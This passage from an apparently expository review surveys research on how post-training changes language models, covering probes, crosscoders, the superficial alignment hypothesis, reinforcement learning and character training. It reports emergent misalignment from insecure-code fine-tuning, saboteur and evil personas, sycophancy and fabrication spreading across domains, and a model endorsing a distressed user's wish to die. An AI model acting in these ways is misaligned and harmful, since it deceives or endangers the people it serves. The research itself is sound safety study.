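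Probes did well, with median d′ values of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. Simple classifiers that counted words did as well or better, so the information needed was simple. Yet the models' own answers were mostly near chance, and some were clearly below it.

Post-training made the models worse on average. With an identical prompt, d′ fell in 14 of 18 comparisons, and the mean change across the six model families was −0.34 (95 percent interval −0.56 to −0.11). In one of the larger drops, Gemma 3 12B's d′ on the textbook summaries fell from 1.64 to 0.68, equivalent to a fall in AUC from about 0.88 to 0.68. Over three wordings of the prompt, the mean change was −0.29, but d′ fell with every wording in only 8 of the 18 comparisons.

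Post-training hardly changed how the models represented the texts. Probes trained on a base model still worked on its post-trained version at the positions of the text. Many of those probes already had the highest score the test allows, which would hide small losses, but on the harder chat messages the largest loss was only 0.16. Post-training changed the representation more at the last position of the prompt, where the model turns what it represents into a word. Probes there lost between 0.7 and 1.9 on average in the top third of the network.

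### The same kind of change can repair an answer

Laubrock found the opposite in a second task, which asked the models whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes separated true from false statements perfectly in all six base models, but several of those models answered badly. On a measure with a maximum of 4.54, OLMo 2's score rose from 0.80 to 3.36 after SFT, and Apertus's rose from −0.88 to 4.54. The Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models already answered perfectly, so post-training had no errors to correct.

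This task also qualifies the finding about the truthfulness direction. In the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models, a probe trained on plain statements got negated ones backwards, with d′ values of −1.28 and −1.43. It was apparently tracking whether the city and country belong together and ignoring the "not". After SFT, a probe trained the same way got negated statements right more often than not, with d′ values of 0.69 in OLMo 2 and 3.05 in Apertus. Du and colleagues did not include their negated statements in the six sets they used to test transfer. Their truthfulness direction can therefore be stable for simple claims even if training changes how the model combines those claims with a "not".

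The training data may explain why post-training would damage one judgment and repair another. Laubrock searched OLMo 2's SFT data, about 940,000 conversations, and found 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true but none to judge who had written a text. Because this evidence is only suggestive, the study also varied the data. It trained every version of the OLMo 2 base model on the same 20,000 ordinary conversations, and gave some versions an additional 1,994 questions about whether a human or an AI had written a news text.

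With correct labels, d′ reached 2.18 on the newspaper segments and 1.39 on the textbook summaries, against −0.06 and 0.03 with random labels. On the chat messages, correct labels made the answers worse (−0.58 against −0.21), although a probe on the same model still scored 1.32. This is probably because some features that mark AI writing in news mark human writing in chats. A probe trained on news in the base model also ranked the chats backwards, and its scores predicted the fine-tuned model's answers to individual messages (rank correlation 0.68).

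About two thousand examples were enough to change which represented information the answers followed, and the change could make the answers better or worse. A probe on the text would have shown almost no change. The experiment did not recreate the decline that OLMo 2's official training caused, and the cause of that decline is still unknown.

### The change begins early

Laubrock combined layers from base and SFT checkpoints and found that the early layers determined the score. In Apertus, which has 32 layers, the base model scored 0.43 on the textbook summaries and the SFT checkpoint scored −0.04. A hybrid with the first 8 layers from the base model and the other 24 from the SFT checkpoint scored 0.59, while the reverse hybrid scored −0.50. In OLMo 2, the first 6 SFT layers were enough to produce the full drop in score. This suggests that post-training does more than change how a model phrases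 a finished judgment, since that kind of change should lie in the last few layers.

Both Apertus hybrids scored outside the range of the two checkpoints they came from, so stitching itself affects the scores, and they don't cleanly measure how much each part of the network contributes. The result was also weaker on the chat messages, where early base layers could undo the effect of SFT but early SFT layers could not produce it. For negated statements, the weights that mattered were in the middle of the network, roughly layers 9 to 16.

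To find where in the prompt the difference was, Laubrock swapped layer-16 states between the base and SFT checkpoints. Swapping the states of the text's own tokens did not change the authorship judgments, but swapping the states after the text, at the question and the answer cue, transferred the whole difference in both directions. Those later positions receive information from the text through attention, and by mid-network they already held what training had changed.

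The two models are similar in size and had the same kind of training, but they differed in their lower layers. For authorship, the text's own states carried part of the change in Apertus and none in OLMo 2. For negation, the text representation changed more in OLMo 2. Its base model gained 82 percent of the repair when it received only the SFT checkpoint's layer 12 states for the statement, with its other states and later layers untouched. This held even when the statement came before the question, so SFT must have changed how OLMo 2 encodes negated statements in general. The same swap transferred at most 23 percent in Apertus, which improved mainly through changes at the answer cue.

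Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, found a similar contrast between kinds of training. The late layers of OpenMath2, a mathematics model built on Llama-3.1-8B, favoured the right mathematical tokens even when they received states from the base model's earlier layers. In instruction-following models built on the same base, the late layers depended heavily on their own altered early layers. A maths-tuned or code-tuned model is a poor guide to what assistant training does.

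In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) fine-tuned three models with LoRA and swapped key-value caches between them and the original models across 12 tasks. The key-value cache is the attention data a transformer stores for all earlier tokens while it writes. Giving the original model the fine-tuned model's cache could transfer the trained behaviour, and the reverse swap could remove it. Training had changed how the model processes the prompt, before it writes any of the answer. Laubrock notes that most of this effect came from the system prompt and the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's.

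### What only the chat model has

Crosscoders point to the same markers, but only after researchers corrected the method. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that most of the features early comparisons had found only in the chat model were false positives. Their large number had suggested that post-training adds many new concepts. Minder and colleagues trained a standard crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. It labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, but by their test 67 percent of those were also present in the base model.

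The fault lies in the penalty that keeps the number of active features small. For each feature, the standard penalty is

fⱼ · (‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖),

which charges for the length of both directions. When a feature matters less in the base model, the cheapest solution can be to shrink its base direction all the way to zero, although the base model does represent the concept. The penalty also makes one shared feature cost exactly as much as two separate ones, one for each model. The crosscoder therefore has no reason to prefer the shared feature, and a concept common to both models can show up as a "chat-only" feature beside a "base-only" twin.

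Minder and colleagues checked each suspect feature by measuring how well its chat direction explained the base model's states. They then replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch. The number of features labeled chat-only fell from 3,176 to 134, and one of those labels was false. Of the 3,176 features that each crosscoder ranked as most chat-specific, 301 passed a strict test in the new crosscoder, compared with 13 in the old one.

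The surviving features make sense for an assistant. Some respond to harmful requests, false claims by the user or instructions about length. One responds far more strongly to "When were you scared?" than to "When are people scared?". Several concern refusal, each with its own triggers. For example, one fired on a remark about disliking French people but not on a question about building a bomb. The single refusal direction may well be an average over several such mechanisms.

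About 40 percent of the chat-only features fired mainly on template tokens. Minder and colleagues took the base model's mid-layer states, replaced only those at template tokens with the chat model's, and ran the chat model's remaining layers. This brought the output as close to the chat model's as adding the most chat-specific half of the features at every position did. The importance of template tokens may help explain why, in *Any-Depth Alignment*, inserting the marker that opens the assistant's turn restored a model's refusal partway through a harmful answer. Laubrock used no template with the base models and still found the change after the text, so the positions that matter may be those where the prompt sets the task, which in a chat include the template.

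Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of "twin" features, one chat-only and one base-only, that pointed in nearly the same direction. In about 60 percent of these pairs, the two features fired mostly in different contexts. The chat and base models seem to encode those concepts similarly but use them on different occasions. A crosscoder cannot reliably distinguish this change in use from a new concept, which the researchers consider a significant limitation.

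A crosscoder can also miss changes altogether. The improved crosscoder found no fine-tuned-only features in a medical model or in a reasoning model trained with RL, both of which started from models that were already post-trained. But an empty result from an ordinary crosscoder is weak evidence that narrow training changed nothing. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports a test on ten models that researchers had deliberately given narrow new behaviours. BatchTopK crosscoders recovered the relevant features in only four or five of the models, depending on the setting, while a version that reserves room for differences recovered them in all ten.

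Most of these comparisons also need the original base model, which a developer who starts from a finished assistant may not have. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends such comparisons to unrelated models, and its comparison of Qwen with Llama found a Qwen feature that controls political censorship.

### Why "surface or deep" is too coarse

After alignment, the text remained as easy to decode as before, but Apertus's authorship judgments got worse. The loss came largely from the first eight layers and affected what the model judged rather than how it phrased the judgment, so it does not fit a simple contrast between encoding and wording. Laubrock regards the results as partial support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, limited to the representation of the text.

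The distinction between representation and readout depends on the layer and position examined. The state at the answer cue is a readout of the text, but later layers also use it as a representation. A claim that post-training "left the representations intact" should therefore specify the property, layer and position. The claim is nearly correct for the truth of simple statements, but false for refusal in Llama when the direction is taken at the end of the prompt.

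A developer using a probe could confirm that a model still represents a request as harmful after further training, even if the model has stopped using that information when it answers. A linear probe can also miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form, and can succeed by relying on cues as shallow as word counts. Patching is a more direct test of whether a model uses information, but Laubrock applied it to authorship and negation, not to harmful requests. The largest model in that study has 12 billion parameters, compared with about a trillion in the Kimi model underlying Cursor's Composer 2.

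## How much does post-training add to what the base model already contains?

Swapping internal states between checkpoints can locate a change, but it doesn't measure how much post-training had to add to what the base model already contained. The best-known answer is that it adds very little. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*, which holds that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining" and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people.

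### A thousand examples, or three

If post-training adds little to what the base model already contains, a small training set should be enough to make the model a good assistant. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no preference training or RL. On 300 test prompts, human judges rated its answers at least as good as those of GPT-4, then the leading model, 43 percent of the time. The model was weaker on safety, which only 13 of the training examples covered. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, including only 6 of the 10 that had malicious intent.

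Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, studied alignment without training a model. They had Llama-2-7B-Chat answer 1,000 prompts and checked how its base model ranked each token of the answers. The token was the base model's top choice in 77.7 percent of cases and among its top three in 92.2 percent. The tokens ranked below the top three were mostly words of style or caution, such as "However" and "cannot".

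Lin and colleagues then gave base models a fixed prompt of 1,011 tokens, which contained general instructions and three example answers. On a five-point safety scale judged by ChatGPT, the score of base Llama-2-7B rose from 1.57 to 4.29. With eight example answers it reached 4.97, close to the official chat version's 5.00. They cautioned that coding, mathematics and interactive agents might still need training, and those are the uses Cursor and Harvey train their models for.

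Both results show that a base model can become a decent assistant with little or no further training, but that doesn't mean the far larger post-training of commercial models adds equally little.

### From a slogan to a number of bits

The superficial alignment hypothesis was hard to test because nobody had defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "format". In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found that performance on tasks with objective scores kept improving as fine-tuning data grew, and that suitable training also made models much better at using new knowledge. They called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) counted as superficial only what a model gains when researchers retrain its final output layer. Those gains were enough for safety and for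 reducing toxic language, but not for grade-school mathematics or for questions that test truthfulness. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that neither study tested the hypothesis as it was meant.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the disputed words with a length. The complexity of a task T at a target score δ is the number of bits in the shortest program P that reaches the score:

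C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }.

If the program may also use a pretrained model's weights θ without counting them towards its length, this becomes

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }.

The information a model contains about a task is how much shorter the program for that task can be when it has access to the model. Under the superficial alignment hypothesis, many useful tasks need a long program without the model but only a short one with it. There is no principled cutoff for "short," so Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot the best score they can reach at each program length.

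No general procedure can find the shortest program. The researchers instead built programs that work, each of which gives an upper bound, in three ways:

- A program can store training examples, fine-tune the model on them when it runs, and then do the task. The model itself compresses the examples. A token to which it gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a token it expects half the time costs one bit.
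- A program can store the weights of a LoRA adapter, at 16 bits per number or fewer.
- A program can store a compressed prompt and leave the weights alone.

The length includes the script but not the software libraries it calls. Prompts generally gave the best scores at the shortest lengths, stored examples at medium lengths, and adapters at the longest.

The models were pretrained checkpoints of SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion). Without adaptation, they solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics. An adaptation program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2 percent. The script for a prompting program takes about 3,700 bits, so the prompt itself probably took only several hundred. A program of about 151 kilobytes reached 78.4 percent, and much longer ones hardly improved on that.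 In translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. Instruction following needed longer programs. The models scored best on IFEval, which checks rules such as "use only lowercase", with a little over 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

One kilobyte is about 8,000 bits, while a model with 7 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each takes up 112 billion bits, 14 million times as much. This ratio doesn't measure how much of the model a one-kilobyte program changes, because fine-tuning on a kilobyte of examples can change every weight, while a prompt changes none.

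Post-training greatly shortens the programs needed for strong performance. Pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes) to reach its best mathematics score, and pretrained SmolLM3 needed one of 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes). With the post-trained versions, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference, and less than a kilobyte was enough for strong performance.

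That kilobyte is what a user still has to supply after post-training, not what post-training added. Olmo 3's post-training used 45 billion tokens, or roughly 180 gigabytes. Both models' post-training included data for the mathematics and instruction tasks, which may explain part of the effect. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best mathematics score from 58.4 to 82.8 percent. No program the researchers tried brought the pretrained checkpoint up to that score, although a better program may exist.

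Some of the older criticism no longer applies under the new definition. Performance can keep rising with more data because the last few points may require far more information than the first. Retraining only the output layer proved an inefficient way to adapt a model, so its failure at mathematics doesn't show that mathematics needs a long program. However, the formal claim is easier to satisfy than the original. It requires only that many tasks need little additional information once the model is available, and it no longer implies that training adds only style. No one can yet measure how much information these tasks require without a model, so the total information a model contains about them remains unknown.

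### Why a short description can make a large difference

Suppose a base model can competently refuse a request for nerve-agent instructions or comply with it. Choosing between the two takes only one bit, so training that sets this bit adds almost no information, but it determines whether the model is safe or dangerous. Something similar happened when Ma and colleagues forced a model's written decision to be "refuse" or "comply".

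In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Base answer math problems, but wherever its most likely next token differed from that of its RL-trained version, they used the RL-trained version's token. This changed only about 4 percent of tokens. On 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model's success rate rose from 10.0 to 18.4 percent, which is 90.5 percent of the gain from RL. Forcing only the first word of its answers to be "Alright" recovered 35 percent of the gain.

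The borrowed tokens also made the base model's answers nearly twice as long, because each one became part of the text the model was continuing. The 77.7 percent token agreement that Lin and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence that alignment changed little, since a few disagreements can change the rest of the answer. The method also consults the RL model at every step, so the 4 percent figure doesn't show that a short program could do the same job. A program would need some other way to know which tokens to insert.

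Another weakness of task complexity as a measure of safety is that it uses average scores. A short program might make a model refuse 99 percent of harmful requests, but making it refuse the remaining 1 percent, where attackers concentrate, might take a much longer one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not test safety behaviour, and program length doesn't show how well a change would survive further training.

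### Does reinforcement learning create new abilities?

Researchers who study RL on problems with checkable answers disagree about the same question. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models by pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

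If a base model solves each of two problems 2 percent of the time, its pass@1 is 2 percent and its pass@256 is 99.4 percent. Suppose RL then raises its success rate to 80 percent on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. Its pass@1 rises to 40 percent because it is far more reliable on the first problem, but its pass@256 falls to 50 percent because it can no longer solve the second.

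Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. RL models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained counterpart by about 9 points with 128 attempts. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems. The base model answered 25 of these problems correctly, and for 24 of them it had produced at least one valid solution. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, raised the whole pass@k curve.

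*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), a study of 20 released RL models, largely supports them. It separates three sources of improvement: finishing before the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. The last source added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems, after subtracting the problems that only the starting model solved. But all 20 models started from reasoning models that had already been post-trained, so this is weaker evidence about RL on a raw base model.

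Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point to a simple cause. When RL compares a group of attempts at the same problem, it commonly turns each attempt's reward rᵢ into an advantage, which sets how much more or less likely training makes that attempt:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are zero, all the advantages are zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

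In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested this with two operations on five-digit strings, rotating the digits and adding three to the first digit. Qwen3-1.7B learned to do each perfectly but never saw them combined. It solved none of the combined problems within 64 attempts, and RL did not help. After training on 100 worked combinations, it solved 6.4 percent of the problems at the first attempt and 18.0 percent within 64. RL then raised these figures to 45.2 and 48.2 percent. So RL extended what the model could solve in 64 attempts, but only once there were some successes to reward. Gemma-3-1B improved with RL despite having solved none of the test problems beforehand, but it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems, so RL had some successes to reward there too.

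When a model can't find correct solutions itself, a teacher can supply them. Cai and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned models on about 20 teacher-written solutions to problems at the edge of their ability, then applied RL. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. Some of the new ability probably came from the teacher, so the result supports the view that distillation adds abilities at least as strongly as it supports the view that RL does.

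Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, blame narrowing on SFT instead. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model and applied RL directly to early checkpoints. After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised its GSM8K pass@1 from about 2 to 18 percent in the runs that succeeded, and pass@32 also rose. Pass@32 fell only when RL followed SFT. But SFT doesn't fully explain the earlier results, because Yue's mathematics experiments also applied RL directly to base models, and a base model may need more than 32 attempts to catch up with its RL-trained version.

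RL may add more when a model acts over many steps. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) varies both the number of attempts and the number of interactions in each, and finds that RL makes new problems solvable when they require several uses of a tool. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL creates new abilities by improving sub-tasks the model can already solve. Suppose a task has five steps and the base model has a 10 percent chance of completing each. It completes all five once in 100,000 attempts, so even 256 attempts will almost always fail. If RL raises the chance for each step to 90 percent, the model succeeds 59 percent of the time. A user would notice the difference, though whether it counts as a new ability or five improved old ones is partly a matter of definition.

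### Small and large post-training

A developer who plans only a little post-training should expect it mostly to select from what the inherited model can already do. The developer can estimate those capabilities beforehand by sampling the model many times, since Bansal and colleagues found that a checkpoint's pass@k generally predicted its performance after RL.

RL also cannot penalise bad behaviour that the model never shows during training, as in Qi and colleagues' account of harmful answers. A short safety run may therefore leave rare inherited misbehaviour unchanged unless the developer finds prompts that elicit it.

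A small adapter doesn't necessarily make a small change. At 16 bits per number, a rank-64 adapter for a single 7,168 by 7,168 matrix holds about 15 million bits, more than 3,000 times the length of the program that brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2 percent. Harvey's method therefore allows far more change than the word "adapter" suggests, though its training may not have produced that much.

Very large post-training runs, like Cursor's, are more likely to add new knowledge or abilities. Continued pretraining gives the model new information, and the most direct evidence for new abilities comes from RL on long tasks with tools. A developer who trains at this scale cannot assume that the inherited safety training covers these abilities, because the original developer may never have tested them.

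Even extensive post-training can have narrow effects. When Bansal and colleagues trained their model on mathematics with RL, its scores on six general benchmarks hardly changed, whereas SFT lowered them by 4 to 8 points on average. Those benchmarks don't measure safety, but if the pattern also holds for conduct, a long RL run on code could add a great deal to the model's coding while leaving most of its other inherited behaviour unchanged.

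## Does character training create a character or select one?

A base model can write in the voice of a patient nurse or a scheming courtier because it has learned to predict text by and about such people. A persona is a character, with traits and values, that a language model can write as. Character training is post-training meant to give an assistant one particular persona. It might build that persona from scratch, or it might select one the base model can already write as. A prompt of a few hundred bits can bring out a base model's ability at mathematics, so a modest amount of training might similarly bring out an existing character.

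### Post-training as evidence

Researchers at Anthropic argued for selection in February 2026, in a proposal they called the persona selection model. It holds that pretraining gives a network a probability distribution over personas. Post-training then shifts that distribution towards the personas most likely to have given the training responses. The character that users end up talking to is the Assistant. When training pairs an input x with a response y, the probability of persona c changes by Bayes' rule:

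P(c | x, y) = P(y | x, c) P(c) / Σ P(y | x, c′) P(c′),

where the sum runs over all personas c′.

Suppose there are only two candidates for the Assistant, a careful programmer with a probability of 0.99 and a saboteur with 0.01. A training example then shows the Assistant answering an ordinary request with insecure code. The careful programmer would do that 2 percent of the time, by mistake, and the saboteur 50 percent of the time. The saboteur's probability rises to

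(0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99) ≈ 0.20.

A second example takes it to 0.86 and a third to 0.99. The network had already learned what saboteurs are like in pretraining, so the examples did not have to teach it that. The proposal is that training produces roughly the result this calculation would, though it doesn't literally carry out the calculation.

The proposal claims less than its name may suggest. It allows for post-training to teach new abilities, such as using the format that a company's tools require. It also doesn't require the Assistant to be one coherent character, since training leaves a distribution of characters that the conversation can shift again. A network can also stop producing the Assistant character altogether. For example, some assistants eventually produce text that resembles raw pretraining data when asked to repeat one word many times.

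The paper leaves open how much of a system's behaviour the Assistant's character explains. On one view, the network has alien goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask, so even a thorough study of the Assistant could miss the danger. On another, the network is a neutral simulator, and any goals belong to the character it simulates. Between these views, training might, for example, add a simple mechanism that switches personas whenever a user seems bored. The system would then pursue engagement even though no single persona had that aim.

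One of Anthropic's own observations is evidence against the view that the model is a purely neutral simulator. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which the user tosses a coin to choose between a dice problem and a request for help with mass poisoning. The model completed the message with the harmless outcome 88 percent of the time and the harmful one 1 percent. Across many such tests, its base model usually gave the two outcomes nearly even odds. So post-training had affected what the model wrote as the user, outside the Assistant's own turns.

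### Training personas into other companies' models

Companies had used character training for some time without publishing full details. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released the first open implementation in *Open Character Training*. They trained 11 personas into each of three finished assistants from other organisations: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The personas included a sarcastic one, a poetic one, a "flourishing" one that puts the good of humanity first, and a deliberately misaligned saboteur.

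The method starts with a constitution, a handwritten list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous constitution includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". In the distillation step, a teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of prompts with the constitution in its system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. The student answers the same prompts without the constitution, and DPO trains the student to favour the teacher's answers over its own.

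In the last step, introspection, the distilled student writes 10,000 reflections on itself, such as an encyclopedia entry about its own character, and has 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. It then goes through SFT on all of this text, which is supposed to fill in details that the constitution leaves out. In one reflection, a nonchalant version of Llama wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

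To measure depth, Maiya and colleagues tested whether a persona had replaced the model's default or was only a role on top of it. They took 500 prompts and added eight instructions to drop the character, one of which told the model to ignore any role-play and answer in a way true to its "real identity". A classifier, trained on answers to the prompts without those instructions, then judged which of the 11 personas each response matched.

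With system prompts, the models often went back to sounding like a generic helpful assistant. Activation steering, which adds a persona's direction to the network's internal states, held up much better in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. Character training scored highest on average, and distillation followed by the introspection step did better than distillation alone.

In a second test, the original model gave the first answer in its usual voice, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more". The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when the classifier identifies every persona correctly. The table also shows how often another model judged the trained model's answers more coherent than those from other methods.

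| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 after an out-of-character turn, distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| F1 after an out-of-character turn, full training | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than a system prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| More coherent than steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |

These good scores show that training changed the default voice more thoroughly than a prompt can, but the classifier recognises writing styles. Maiya and colleagues describe their method as changing manner more than content. In their example, Llama refuses to say where to buy steroids, and the sarcastic, casual and poetic versions also refuse, each in its own style. A model staying sarcastic when told to be serious is weak evidence that the flourishing persona would put humanity first when that required a sacrifice.

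The flourishing persona is meant to be candid and tell hard truths. Yet when Qwen took on that persona, its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 54.7 to 47.9 percent. This may not be a failure of character, since candour isn't the same as accuracy, but it is a reason for caution because a model can sound candid and still be wrong.

### A narrow lesson that changes the whole character

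The best-known evidence that training acts on whole personas is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025. They fine-tuned aligned models to write code with security holes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the models also gave toxic and harmful responses to general prompts, with the strongest effects in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational.

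The two-persona calculation reproduces this pattern. If a teacher asks for an example of insecure code, the careful programmer is as likely as the saboteur to supply it, so the saboteur's probability stays at 0.01 however many examples follow. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead describes narrow fine-tuning as eroding the earlier safety training. Erosion probably plays some part, but by itself it doesn't easily explain why a stated educational purpose would prevent the damage.

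Traits also spread when researchers train them on purpose. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating character in one subject area, then testing them in others, including health, careers and car maintenance. Sycophancy and confident fabrication carried over strongly. The evil character carried over less, perhaps because existing safety training counteracted it.

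*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) uses context to reduce how much of an unwanted trait a model picks up in training. The method leaves the training responses unchanged but adds a system prompt that asks for the trait. In a simple demonstration, GPT-4.1 was trained on mathematics answers in capitalised Spanish, with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish". When tested without that prompt, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. In tests on emergent misalignment, training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the broad misalignment from three datasets, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

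The prompt's content matters. A line about writing code for users gave no protection when it didn't mention errors in the code, even though it was worded much like a successful prompt. In another experiment, the researchers first taught a model that a character called Alice writes in capitals. A prompt that relies on an invented fact like this works as an inoculation only after the model has learned it.

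All this fits the selection view, but it also fits a simpler explanation that needs no personas. Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change generally. Lyu and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain refusals. The persona account adds predictions about which other behaviours will change along with the trained one, but not always before the results are known. For example, Tan and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by training a model to profess odd tastes, such as a liking for "out-of-tune recorder solos". They propose that the network associates such answers with malice, which may be right, but hardly anyone would have predicted it.

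Inoculation doesn't remove the trait entirely. A later system prompt such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment in inoculated models, even though that prompt wasn't used in training. The method also depends on finding a prompt that elicits the trait. In the emergent-misalignment experiments of *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), candidate prompts often failed to elicit it, possibly because the original model refused to follow them.

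### Personas as directions in the network

If post-training selects among existing personas, the base model should already represent them. Researchers can check this with persona vectors. They extract a vector by prompting a model to show a trait and then its opposite, and subtracting the average internal state in the second case from that in the first, much as they do for refusal. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on post-training, the procedure needs only a plain-language description of the trait. Developers can use the vectors to monitor or steer a model.

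Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for the origin of four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. Their team is at EPFL, a Swiss university, and so gives a check on the idea from outside Anthropic. They used 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B. To suit base models, they described a character called Alex and had the model continue a text about what Alex would do. Another model discarded continuations that were incoherent or failed to show the trait. They then steered with

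h ← h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖,

where h is the internal state, v the persona vector and μ the typical length of a state at that layer. The constant c is therefore the size of the push as a fraction of that length.

Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining, and vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the fully post-trained model. Humour emerged much later than evil and had barely emerged by the end. Of the post-training stages, DPO weakened the effects of the evil and sycophantic vectors the most, while SFT weakened only the effect of the impolite one.

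Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining forms the persona and post-training adjusts how strongly it is expressed. That's a reasonable summary for these traits, but the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, so the direction was recognisable but far from fixed. In Apertus 8B, where most of the findings held up, evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the post-trained model. Even when an early vector does work, it shows only that the network can produce the trait, not that the Assistant has it.

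In *The Assistant Axis*, a study from Anthropic and its research fellowships, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked where the Assistant lies among a model's other personas. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, and averaged each model's internal states for every role. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, gave nearly the same main direction in all three models. It ran from bards, ghosts and tricksters to professional roles such as reviewer and consultant, and the default Assistant was almost at the professional end.

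The researchers then defined the Assistant Axis as the average state of the default Assistant minus the average state across the roles. To test whether the axis predates post-training, they took it from post-trained models and used it to steer the Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B base models. When steered towards the Assistant end, the base models completed "My job is to" more often in the voice of therapists and consultants, and less often with a spiritual calling. The direction therefore already represented something like "helpful professional" before post-training, and seems to have become associated with being an AI later.

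This is good evidence of inheritance, but it doesn't show that the base model had set the Assistant apart on its own, because the researchers needed the post-trained model to find the direction. Post-training also adds something, since Minder and colleagues found a few chat-only features with no counterpart in the base model.

To test how firmly post-training holds a model at the Assistant's end, Lu and colleagues had other AI models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant during coding and writing help, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. In one of the worst cases, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

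"Drift" is a slightly misleading word for this, because the models were mostly reacting to the user's latest message. That message predicted where the next response would fall (R² between 0.53 and 0.77) but hardly predicted the change from the previous response. Across a large set of role prompts, distance from the Assistant correlated moderately with harmful answers on the following turn (0.39 to 0.52). Harm also depended on the persona, and answers in the angel role were less harmful than answers in the demon role at a similar distance.

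Lu and colleagues could hold models in place with a method they call activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

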